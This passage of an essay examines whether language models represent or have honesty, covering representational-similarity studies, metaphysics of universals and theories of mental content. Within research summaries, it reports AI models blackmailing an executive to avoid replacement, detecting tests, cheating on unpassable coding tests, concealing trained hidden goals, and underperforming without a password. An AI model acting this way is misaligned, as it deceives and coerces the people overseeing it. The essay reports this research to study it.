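2. Within each model, compute the inner product of every pair of activations, by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A larger product means that the model treats two items as more similar. The resulting table is the model's *kernel*.
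3. Compare the two kernels. Huh and colleagues took each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each model, counted how many the models had in common, divided by *k* and averaged over all items.

Suppose *k* is 3, and the nearest neighbours of a cat picture in the vision model are a lion, a tiger and a dog. If the neighbours of its caption in the language model are the captions for the lion, the tiger and a sofa, then the overlap for that item is 2/3.

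Another common score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which uses the whole table. After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, linear CKA is

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (√(Σ Aᵢⱼ²) × √(Σ Bᵢⱼ²))

where A and B are the two tables and the sums run over all cells. It is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale. In the square, each case scores 0.5 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −0.5 with the opposite corner, both before and after the swap, so CKA is 1. As Usama and Chang (2026) note in *Convergence Without Understanding*, CKA ignores rotations and reflections generally. Neighbour overlap ignores them too, because they don't change distances. Two models could therefore be perfectly aligned while one encodes honesty along the axis that the other uses for truth.

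Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more similar to one another. They also found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its kernel resembled those of vision models. Language models that were closer to a particular vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. They acknowledge that different senses carry different information. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. This matters for honesty because a photograph of a witness rarely shows what she believes.

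### The dispute over convergence

In 2026, several groups disputed how much of this similarity is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity by chance. The CKA score expected by chance grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, so wider models score as more similar even when they have nothing in common. Deeper models also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For two models with 32 layers each, that match is the highest of 1,024 comparisons.

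Their correction shuffles the captions many times, so that they go with the wrong pictures, and recomputes the best match each time. The score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. For example, if a pair of models scores 0.40 and this threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are close together but not on how far apart items are, and named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

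In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration may have removed the trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the threshold for the best match closely follows the highest chance level, even if the best match is in a different layer. If the highest chance level rises faster with model size than the best match does, calibration will penalise large models too much. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four model families, averaged over vision models.

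| Model family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared models only at a middle layer or only at the last layer, the calibrated trend had the same sign as the uncalibrated one in all four families. They consider it open whether models converge globally. The evidence on both sides is thin, since the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on three model sizes each. Small technical choices can also reverse a trend. At the middle layer, changing how they prepared the activations moved the BLOOMZ trend from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

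You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the earlier studies mixed up two questions: whether models agree only about close neighbours or about the whole collection of items, and whether they agree only on which items are related or also on the distances between them. To measure agreement over the whole collection without comparing distances, they built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the items, and counted how many links two models shared. This score was above chance for all 204 pairs of models, generally rose with model size, and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

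They then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models. At a fairly strict setting, where a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.37, only 5.8% of the neighbour score and 5.5% of the tree score remained. This weighting inevitably lowers the scores somewhat, but it also weakened the tendency for larger models to agree more. You and colleagues conclude that models share relations much more than distances, both locally and globally.

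Shi and colleagues doubt that the agreement is global. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and in their tests such links made up about 88% of those that two models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score. They also found only modest agreement. In a set of 256 pictures, vision and language models typically shared about 9% of each picture's ten nearest neighbours, where chance would give about 4%. In a set of 16,384 pictures, the overlap was about 14 times the chance level but still less than 1%.

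The structuralist's reply to the square doesn't require the model to match exact distances, because Mary's answer would break the tie even if the model got only their order right. But the order has to be right for the cases that distinguish honesty from truth, and a slight overlap among neighbours in a collection of captioned pictures gives little reason to expect that.

Another problem is that untrained models can resemble each other more than trained ones do. Usama and Chang ran 14 language models on 800 problems from tests of mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then repeated the comparison with untrained models, which had random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 between two untrained models and 0.612 between two trained ones. The models' width may have inflated these scores, because the study used plain CKA. But neighbour overlap, which doesn't have this problem, was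 also higher for untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained ones. Usama and Chang think that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

The result doesn't refute Huh and colleagues, who mainly compared vision models with one another and with language models, whereas the models here all process text in broadly the same way. But it does count against treating similarity between models as a sign that they represent something. Two untrained networks, which have learned nothing about honesty or anything else, can be more alike than two trained models. Similarity isn't a good sign of correct answers either. On the truthfulness questions, trained models were more alike where most of them were wrong than where most were right, while in mathematics the reverse was true.

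### What agreement between models leaves open

Even if the critics are wrong and all capable models do converge on one geometry, the structure of the world is only one possible explanation. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a geometry but reject this Platonic explanation. The similarity might instead come from the training algorithms, from how human brains process information, or from the conditions on Earth under which people produced all the data. The last two possibilities are hard to dismiss for honesty, since models learn about it largely from what people write. A shared structure could reflect what people tend to call honest, even when they are mistaken.

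Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that agreement between models can't by itself determine what any of them represents. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's problem about error, in which a horse seen in bad light sets off the same internal state as a dog. Suppose two models both group smooth, confident lies with honest answers. They might both represent honesty and make the same mistake, or they might both represent sounding honest and make no mistake. Their kernels would match in either case, so the match can't settle which of the two they represent, even if more models group the answers the same way.

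Landau and Keren object to moving from similar encodings to claims about what the encodings are about. They don't object to engineers using the word "representation" for any useful internal encoding, or to a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which models merely converge on similar statistics. To justify a claim about content, they think, researchers would have to identify the particular states that carry it, find which later parts of the model use those states, and explain how the states contribute to the model's successes and failures at a task. For honesty, this would mean finding a task that the model does better when the pattern correctly separates honest from dishonest speakers, and worse when it only picks out those who sound honest.

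## What would it be for honesty to be instantiated in a model?

Philosophers say that an honest witness instantiates honesty, meaning that she has it, rather than representing it as a portrait represents a duke. They also say that a token instantiates its type, so each printed "chair" instantiates the word "chair". Someone who thinks that a model has only something like honesty may mean that nothing in the model instantiates honesty or the concept of honesty. This assumes that having a property is different from resembling the things that have it, an assumption that philosophers have disputed since Plato.

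### Plato's Forms

In Plato's *Parmenides* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926), a young Socrates talks with the philosopher Parmenides. Socrates believes that justice, beauty and goodness exist apart from just, beautiful and good things. Fowler calls them "ideas", and other translators call them "Forms". A just act is just because it "partakes" of justice. Socrates isn't sure whether there are also Forms of man, fire and water. He thinks Forms of hair, mud and dirt would be absurd, but it sometimes bothers him that what is true of one thing may be true of all.

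Parmenides asks what it is for a thing to partake of a Form. He argues that if the whole Form is in each of many things, it is separate from itself. Socrates suggests that a Form could be like a day, which is in many places at once. Parmenides compares this to spreading a sail over a crowd, with only part of the sail over each person. But if a large thing has only a part of largeness, something smaller than largeness makes it large, which both men find unreasonable.

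Philosophers call his next argument the Third Man. If a mountain, a whale and a temple are all large because they partake of largeness, and largeness is also large, then all four must partake of a second Form of largeness, then by the same reasoning of a third, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley’s Regress* (2017), the argument assumes that things with a common feature must all partake of one Form, that a Form can't explain its own case, and that largeness is itself large. Modern readers tend to reject the last assumption, and the regress can't start without it. The equivalent assumption, that honesty is itself honest, is even less plausible, because honesty can't hold beliefs or make statements as an honest witness does.

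Socrates then wonders whether Forms are only thoughts in people's minds. Parmenides answers that a thought must be a thought of something, and that the Form would be that something, the single feature common to all the cases. He adds that if things partook of thoughts, then either everything would think or some thoughts wouldn't think. This is an early argument for distinguishing concepts from properties. A juror's thought about honesty, for example, isn't what makes the witness honest.

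Socrates next suggests that Forms are patterns, and that other things partake of them by resembling them. Parmenides points out that if a thing is like a Form, the Form is like the thing. He also holds that things are alike only if they partake of the same Form. So if a witness is honest because she resembles honesty, she and honesty must both partake of a further Form, which they must also resemble, and so on. He concludes that things don't partake of Forms by resembling them. The argument works only if every resemblance has to be explained by a shared Form. Someone who rejects this can still explain shared properties by resemblance, but can't also explain the resemblance by shared properties.

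### Universals, tropes and resemblances

Suppose Ruth and Omar both give honest evidence in court. Realists such as David Armstrong think that when two things share a property, a single thing, called a universal, is wholly present in both. Trope theorists think Ruth's honesty and Omar's honesty are two separate but similar things, called tropes. Resemblance nominalists deny that there are universals or tropes, and think honest people are honest because they resemble one another.

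These theories may not apply to honesty directly. Gonzalo Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *Class Nominalism and Resemblance Nominalism*, takes the dispute to be about what makes it true that things have "sparse" or natural properties. Mass and electric charge are the usual examples. Honesty may not be a sparse property, in which case the theories apply to whatever more basic properties make a speaker honest. Philosophers often use everyday properties as examples anyway, which makes the arguments easier to follow.

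Resemblance nominalism faces serious objections, though it may seem natural to anyone who works with similarities between activations. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Resemblance Nominalism*, a review of Rodriguez-Pereyra's book, discusses them. One is that two properties may belong to exactly the same things. If every honest speaker says what the trainers reward, and everyone who says what the trainers reward is honest, then the same speakers resemble one another in both cases, and the theory seems to count one property where there are two. Rodriguez-Pereyra answers by including merely possible things. Even if no actual speaker is honest when honesty would forfeit a reward, there could have been one. Critics object to this reliance on possible things, which *The Superiority of Universals over Resemblance Nominalism* (2020) lists among the theory's faults. Researchers use a less extravagant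 version of the same idea when they write test cases in which the honest answer differs from the rewarded one.

Another objection is that things can resemble one another in pairs without all sharing a property. Suppose one answer is honest and brief, another is brief and formal, and a third is formal and honest. Any two of them share one of these properties, but all three share none of them. Demirli (2025), in *The Metaphysics of Sparse Properties and Deep Resemblance Nominalism*, treats resemblance as a relation among many things rather than between pairs. A nominalist who accepts this view could deny that the three answers resemble one another as a group.

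Bertrand Russell raised a further problem in 1911–12. Ruth resembles Omar, and one oak resembles another, so both pairs are cases of resemblance. If they are cases of resemblance because they share a universal, then universals exist after all. If it is because the two resemblances resemble each other, then that third resemblance needs explaining too, and so on. Armstrong suggested on the nominalist's behalf that this regress is harmless. Rodriguez-Pereyra denies that it starts. He holds that Ruth and Omar alone make it true that they resemble each other, and that their resemblance is not an extra thing to classify. Other nominalists tried to stop the regress by choosing paradigms, so that being honest means resembling the paradigms of honesty. In *Paradigms and Russell’s Resemblance Regress* (2004), Rodriguez-Pereyra argues that this doesn't help.

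Realists and trope theorists face a regress of their own, named after the British philosopher F. H. Bradley. In *Appearance and Reality* (1893), he asked what unites the whiteness, sweetness and hardness of a lump of sugar. If a relation unites them, it is one more item that must be connected to the qualities. Later philosophers turned the argument against universals. Suppose that Ruth is honest and Mary isn't. Mary and honesty both exist, since Ruth has honesty, so it must take something more to make Mary honest. Adding the relation of instantiation isn't enough, because it exists too, holding between Ruth and honesty, and Mary still isn't honest. A further relation connecting Mary, honesty and instantiation would raise the same problem, and so on without end.

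C. D. Broad thought Bradley was treating relations as if they were things, like someone who thinks string can't hold two objects together unless glue fixes it to each of them, and more glue fixes the glue. P. F. Strawson and Gustav Bergmann appealed instead to a special tie that isn't a relation, though critics find it more obscure than relations. Armstrong came to think that the fact that Ruth is honest is basic and unites Ruth and honesty by itself. William Vallicella objected that this leaves the unity unexplained. Armstrong also argued that a regress here would be as harmless as one about truth. If it is true that Ruth is honest, then it is true that this is true, and so on, but a single fact makes all of these true.

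The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regresses that reveal some other fault in a theory from those that may by themselves be a reason to reject it. The Third Man regress reveals a faulty assumption, that largeness is itself large. It is less clear what fault Bradley's and Russell's regresses reveal, so they are easier to accept, and the dispute between the theories remains open.

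### Is it the thing itself or only a resemblance?

If resemblance nominalism is true, being honest consists in resembling honest things, so a witness or model that resembles them in every way that matters cannot lack honesty. The nominalist can still tell honest answers from convincing lies, because an honest answer has to resemble all other honest answers. A convincing lie resembles many of them, but it has nothing in common with some of the clumsy ones.

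Realists distinguish having a property from resembling the things that have it, but something can do both. Two genuine banknotes resemble each other, and both are instances of the same type of note. A good forgery also resembles them but isn't an instance, because the central bank didn't issue it. Similarly, if concepts are mental representations, a pattern in a model and a pattern in Ruth's brain could resemble each other and both be tokens of the concept of honesty. A sceptic who says that the model's pattern *only* resembles the concept therefore has to say what it lacks.

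None of these theories can help researchers choose between two directions. In the toy example of formal and honest answers, the direction (2, 0) tracked honesty alone, while (2, 2) mixed it with formality and counted a formal lie as honest. A realist would say that the formal lie doesn't instantiate the universal honesty, a trope theorist that it has no honesty trope, and a resemblance nominalist that it doesn't resemble all the honest answers. They agree that the lie isn't honest, and they would all learn that (2, 2) is the wrong direction by testing it on a formal lie.

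Realists about universals and resemblance nominalists expect the same probes to succeed on new cases, but they disagree about the best explanation of that success. *The Superiority of Universals* argues that resemblance nominalism can't adequately explain why our inductive practices are reliable, which includes why a probe trained on some honest answers should work on others. A realist can say that the new answers share a universal with the old ones, whereas a nominalist has to take their resemblance as basic.

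### Representing a property and having it

A word can represent a property without having it. The word "long" isn't long, and it is an accident that the word "short" is short. Honesty is a property of speakers and of what they say. An activation is neither, so it can't be honest or dishonest, even if it represents honesty perfectly. Representing honesty doesn't make a speaker honest either, since a con artist can understand honesty and still deceive people.

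A study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good illustration because the difference between representing an emotion and having one is familiar. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", without using the word or its direct synonyms. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token on, then over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

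The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that he felt great because he had just taken Tylenol and his pain was gone. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The user wasn't terrified, so the vector must respond to something besides the speaker's emotion, apparently the fact that the situation is frightening.

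Sofroniew and colleagues also steered with the vectors. In one scenario, the model plays a company's AI assistant and reads in emails that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. A small amount of steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and the same amount towards "calm" lowered it to 0%. These results come from an earlier version of the model, because the final one too often detected that it was in a test. On programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In an example of such cheating, the model's text showed no clear sign of desperation.

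It is less certain that the vectors represent exactly the emotions they are named after. Scherbakov and colleagues found that a "calm" vector computed against the average of other emotions mostly measures pleasantness. But steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain these results.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its behaviour. They call the resulting patterns of behaviour "functional emotions" and stress that these don't imply the model feels anything. They also found differences from human emotion. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters, and they tend to track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. A person who has had terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.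 The researchers trained a probe to find a lasting emotion in a speaker. It did well on held-out dialogues like those it was trained on, but its strongest matches in ordinary documents contained little discernible emotion. They say a lasting state could still exist in a form their probes would miss.

An active "desperate" vector therefore isn't enough to show that the model is desperate, since the model might be processing text about someone who is. But representing a property can help cause a model to behave as if it had that property. This may also be true of honesty, since adding an honesty direction made models lie less. If so, we could speak of "functional honesty" in the same sense. Functional honesty might be closer to real honesty than functional fear is to real fear, because fear seems to involve a feeling and honesty doesn't obviously involve one.

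### Behaviour, disposition and motive

For a model, being honest could mean giving honest answers, being disposed to give them, or giving them for the right reason. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports attempts to make dishonest models more honest, and the results have different implications for each of these possibilities.

Wang and colleagues tested two older Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3.5, in five settings. In one, a model obeyed instructions written in a simple cipher and denied knowing of any. In another, researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which included putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal this. The others involved roles that put pressure on the model to lie, wrong answers to users with harmful plans, and mathematics that the model did well only when the prompt contained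 a password. On average, the models gave honest answers 27% of the time. This average is a poor guide to ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues chose settings where the models were dishonest. For the harmful plans, they kept only questions that the model had answered wrongly, so its honesty rate there started at 0%.

They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on examples unrelated to the five settings. In one example, a system prompt tells a car-repair assistant to play down serious faults, and the assistant admits to having deceptive instructions when a user asks. The training raised the average honesty rate to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%.

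If honesty is just a matter of behaviour, these models became more honest. But the honesty rate counts some surprising answers as honest, such as one that helps a user steal a neighbour's WiFi password. Wang and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the model believes is false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. They include cases where the model generally knows the truth but has become confused, which wouldn't be lies by the traditional definition. They chose this definition because it covers the falsehoods that someone could in principle detect with access to the model alone.

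A disposition concerns what a thing would do, even if it never does it. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it. Similarly, an honest model would give honest answers to questions nobody has asked yet. The fine-tuning gives some evidence of a disposition, because its effects spread from confessions about system prompts to ciphers and mathematics. Fine-tuning on computer code, web text or ordinary instructions had clearly less effect, so the models weren't just forgetting how they had learned to lie. The disposition was uneven, however. With the best combination of training and prompting, honesty rates were close to 80% or higher in three settings, but the model with the hidden goal improved much less. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well that model knows its own goal, so some of its false answers may be sincere.

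It is also unclear who has the disposition to be honest. Wang and colleagues tried to train a separate persona that would always be honest while leaving the usual assistant unchanged. The honest persona still lied sometimes, and training it made the usual assistant more honest too, so in these models, at least, honesty did not belong neatly to one persona.

A disposition to give honest answers may still not be enough. Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who never overcharges anyone because fair dealing is good for business. He may be perfectly reliable, but many people would hesitate to call him honest. A fine-tuned model might likewise confess because it was trained to, with no regard for whether the user is misled. Another of Wang and colleagues' techniques shows that the honesty rate is poor evidence of motives. They added random noise to the model's activations, which worked extremely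 well in the password setting. Random noise carries no information about honesty and can't give a model a reason to be honest. It presumably disrupted whatever kept the model from using its full ability.

If honesty requires the right motive, then being honest depends partly on having the concept of honesty. The child who blurts out her thoughts has a disposition to be honest, and so, in a thin sense, does the stock-control program. But neither is motivated by honesty, since that would take some grasp of what honesty is. To show that a model has this motive, researchers would need to find a state in it that is about honesty rather than reward or approval, and show that its answers depend on that state.

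## What makes an internal state stand for honesty and not for something close to it?

A state in a model might respond to honesty, to a confident tone or to whatever wins approval, and these go together in most answers. Philosophers faced the same difficulty with brain states long before language models existed. Most of their theories explain what a state represents in terms of things that don't already involve meaning, such as causes, selection or patterns of inference. These theories imply different answers about what a model's honesty direction represents.

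### Information and causes

On informational theories, mental states are about the world in roughly the way that smoke carries information about fire, or a thermometer about temperature. On Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that something is so only if its probability, given the state and some background conditions, is 1. Looser versions require only that the state make it more probable. Causal theories explain what a state is about by what produces it. They can explain why a photograph of one identical twin is of her and not of her sister, although it looks equally like both.

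Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet such conditions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without describing the rules or the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those activations changed the moves it predicted. They also reply to the objection that models have no causal contact with the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes a model's activations. A state also needn't be caused by what it represents. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

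By this standard the honesty direction carries information about honesty, but it also carries information about many other things. Suppose researchers collect 200 answers.

| | Confident tone | Hesitant tone |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 20 |
| Dishonest | 20 | 80 |

Suppose also that the direction is active for every honest answer and every confident lie, 120 answers in total. Of these, 100 are honest, so activity raises the probability of honesty from 0.5 to 0.83. But 100 of the 120 are also confident, so activity raises the probability of a confident tone by the same amount. A looser informational theory therefore gives no reason to prefer one reading over the other. On the strict theory, the direction carries neither piece of information, because neither probability is 1, and its activity guarantees only that an answer is honest or confident.

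Suppose both honesty and a confident tone reliably set off an internal state in a model. If a state is about whatever reliably sets it off, this one is about being honest or sounding confident, so responding to a confident lie is not an error. Any apparent error can be counted as part of the state's content in this way. This is a version of Fodor's disjunction problem.

Dretske replied that a state's content depends on the information it carried by the end of a learning period, so if the state later responds to something else, that counts as an error. Fodor objected that a confident lie would also have activated the state during the learning period if the learner had encountered one then. Dretske's reply is even weaker for language models, because their training text contains many confident lies.

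Fodor's own solution, as Goldstein and Levinstein summarise it, is to compare the links between a state and its causes. Zebras activate a person's concept of a zebra, and so do mules painted to look like zebras. But the mules activate it only because zebras do, while zebras would activate it even if painted mules couldn't, so the concept is about zebras. Similarly, a direction is about honesty if confident lies activate it only because honest answers do. In another model, honest answers might activate the direction only because they usually sound confident, and the direction would then be about confidence. If neither link depended on the other, the direction would be about the disjunction.

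A model encounters honesty only through text. If certain features of the text activate the direction, then honest answers seem to activate it only because they have those features, and by Fodor's test the direction would represent the features, not honesty. Our concept of a zebra raises the same problem, since zebras activate it through their striped appearance. A defender of the test can reply that the concept doesn't depend on any single appearance, because zebras could still activate it through a hoofprint or a zoo sign. The story vectors worked in languages left out of their training stories, which suggests that something similar may hold for some directions in models.

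Beckmann and Queloz distinguish a state's sensitivity to a thing from its specificity. A state is sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge if it responds when the bridge comes up, and specific if its strongest responses occur only then. In the toy example, the direction is sensitive to honesty but not specific to it. They add that even perfect specificity may not convince a sceptic, because any system that predicts text well will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, and correlating with something isn't obviously the same as being about it.

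### What did training select the state for?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why hearts survived natural selection. In theories by Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander, Nicholas Shea and, in his later work, Dretske, a state represents, roughly, whatever it has the function of tracking. These theories allow for error because a state can fail to perform its function. If the honesty direction has the function of tracking honesty, then activating on a confident lie is an error, however often it happens.

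Training could give an internal state its function. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection, because it keeps the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that reduce prediction error. Unlike mutations, changes to weights aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, because both processes make some outcomes count as success. Beckmann and Queloz report a similar argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière.

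It is harder to say *which* function training supplies. Toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and these states helped their ancestors catch flies. Neander thinks such a state represents something small, dark and moving. Others think it represents food, in which case a toad that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food. Selection favoured responding to both at once, because in the toad's environment small, dark, moving things were usually food.

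Honesty and confidence usually appear together in a model's training text, but there are exceptions. A novel may contain a confident con man and an honest witness who mumbles. A model that represented the con man as honest would do badly at predicting a later chapter in which he burns incriminating letters. If cases like this shaped the direction, its function is to track honesty. If they were too rare to affect the weights, training never selected for tracking honesty rather than confidence, and the theory gives no definite answer about which one the direction stands for.

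Later fine-tuning may give a state a different function. People or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Suppose the raters catch eight lies in ten. A state that tracks what the raters will accept then earns more reward than one that tracks honesty, because it also permits the two lies they miss. Its function would be to track what seems honest to raters. Pre-training could develop a direction because it helps predict what speakers do next, and fine-tuning could keep the same direction because it helps win approval. Function theorists disagree about how much weight to give recent selection. On some versions of the theory, the direction could change from representing honesty to representing approval even if the direction itself stayed the same.

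Training may also not have selected the direction that researchers compute. In the earlier toy example, (2, 2) was a mixture of honesty and formality. Training might have selected one state for honesty and another for formality, but none for the mixture.

The most famous objection to function-based theories comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and by pure coincidence turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, behaves exactly as Davidson would, but he has no history of selection, so on a simple function-based theory none of his states represents anything. Many people find this absurd. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained model, every probe and steering experiment would give the same results as on the trained model, but on this theory the honesty direction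 would represent nothing.

Millikan accepts the conclusion about Swampman, and Davidson himself denied that Swampman has thoughts. Shea softens the conclusion by allowing functions to come from an individual's own learning and from what helps it persist, so Swampman would start to acquire contents after he had existed for a while. An ordinary copy of a model isn't like Swampman, because training explains why the copied weights are as they are. Still, anyone who thinks content should depend on what a system can do now will find function-based theories hard to accept.

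### Could a chatbot have concepts that a text predictor lacks?

When OpenAI's GPT-3 was new, function-based theories led to an argument that chatbots could share human concepts but models that only predict text could not. The parts of a system get their functions from what the whole system is for. GPT-3 was for continuing text, so it needed information about words. It may have represented only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, and not that John succeeded Richard, even though it answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly. People later used GPT-3 to answer questions, but that didn't change the functions of its parts, because only the purposes that shaped a system count.

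A chatbot built to advise patients, by contrast, can have states with the function of tracking rashes, because its advice is good only if the user really has the rash she describes. To have *concepts*, it must also be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent a swollen ankle and a red arm, for example, it must also be able to represent a red ankle and a swollen arm. This ability would be useful to such a chatbot when it formed and tested a diagnosis.

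If this argument is right, a pure text predictor's honesty direction can at most be about text, such as the kind honest people write. An assistant trained to answer users honestly could have a direction that is about honesty itself.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would benefit from some grasp of physics. Similarly, natural selection favours only what leaves more offspring, yet toads represent flies, or at least small dark things. Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves and ended up representing the board. A defender of the original argument could answer that a list of Othello moves determines the board, so the board is arguably a fact about the list. Honesty is a harder case because whether a sentence is honest can depend on who says it.

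The dispute matters less for current products than it did for GPT-3, because Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini have all had further training in answering users and so count as chatbots. But this raises again the question of whether that training rewarded honesty or approval.

### Meaning from relations to other concepts

Understanding "and" seems to involve little more than making certain inferences. One can infer "A and B" from A and B taken separately, and can infer either of them from "A and B". Conceptual-role theories extend this idea to other concepts. On these theories, a state is about honesty if it is connected to other thoughts by the inferences that the concept of honesty should support. For example, someone who thinks George was honest when he said there were weapons should infer that he believed it, but not that it was true. The concept of sounding confident has a different role, because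 a speaker can sound confident without believing what he says.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have used a conceptual-role theory to argue that language models can learn meanings from the relations between words. Experiments can test whether a model's concept has the right role. In one that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, GPT-4 read stories about objects such as a bundle of cloth on a stick, and judged whether each was a mop. Problems with the object's structure or use affected the judgments more than problems with its maker's intention, as they do in people. Researchers could test a model's concept of honesty as a whole in a similar way, by varying a speaker's belief, the truth of her statement and her wish to mislead. On a conceptual-role theory, the honesty direction has no content by itself, and would get it only from its relations to the model's other states.

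The main objection is that no two thinkers make exactly the same inferences. Some philosophers think that a lie must be meant to deceive, and others don't. If every inference counts, they have different concepts of lying and aren't disagreeing. If only some count, a defender of the theory has to say which ones. The inference from "she is honest" to "she believes what she says" surely counts. The inference to "she tells no white lies" probably doesn't, since people argue about it. Suppose a model treats every false statement as dishonest, including George's. It might have a mistaken view of honesty, or a correct view of truthfulness and the wrong word for it. A natural standard for sharing a concept is making similar enough inferences, but we would need a threshold to decide which of these is the case.

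Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a different objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. An electronic AND gate gives a high voltage only if both its inputs are high, so it follows the pattern of "and". But it doesn't mean "and", because its voltages don't stand for statements. If we took a high voltage to mean "false", the same gate would follow the pattern of "or". This resembles Newman's objection to bare structure. Some philosophers respond by requiring the right causes as well as the right role, which brings back the problem of choosing among causes.

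### Borrowing a concept from other speakers

Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. Tyler Burge described a man who believes his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, and when a doctor tells him so, he accepts the correction. Burge thinks the man had a false belief about arthritis all along. In a community that also used the word for pains in the thigh, a man exactly like him on the inside would have had a different concept and a true belief.

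According to this view, called social externalism, if the model that calls George dishonest is suitably connected to our use of "honest", it has our concept and applies it badly.

The argument about chatbots also relies on social externalism. A chatbot that calls a marker-pen drawing on skin a tattoo, and stops when the user corrects it, defers to other speakers much as Burge's patient does. A chatbot can also track things through what people tell it. It has never had a headache, but it can have a state that correlates with users' headaches because users report them.

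Honesty is less straightforward, partly because liars seldom report that they are lying. No profession settles what honesty is the way doctors settle what arthritis is, so a model would have to defer to competent speakers in general. A model that gives in to whichever user is complaining isn't deferring to competent speakers, since it would accept a bad correction as readily as a good one.

For the honesty direction, the main limitation of social externalism is that it is about which concept goes with a word, not which activations carry that concept. Golechha and Dao's dishonesty direction, for instance, was only weakly tied to words about deception. A model could share our concept of honesty through its use of "honest", while the direction a probe finds stands for something else.

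Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, relies to some extent on shared usage. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses the document's principles in training to criticise and revise its own answers. According to the preface, the document applies words like "virtue" and "wisdom" to Claude partly because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. An externalist would see an advantage in using the common word "honesty", because it lets Anthropic refer to honesty itself, including cases that nobody there has thought of.

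But the document also adjusts common usage. It sets a higher standard of honesty than many people expect of each other, and rules out the white lie of claiming to love a disappointing gift. The first of its seven components of honesty, "truthful", means sincerely asserting only what one believes. That is closer to what philosophers usually call honesty, and George would meet that definition. Social externalists can accept such changes, because people who disagree about the details can still be talking about the same thing. A function theorist would instead ask whether the training rewarded honest answers or answers that survived the model's own criticism.

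### Do a model's words mean anything?

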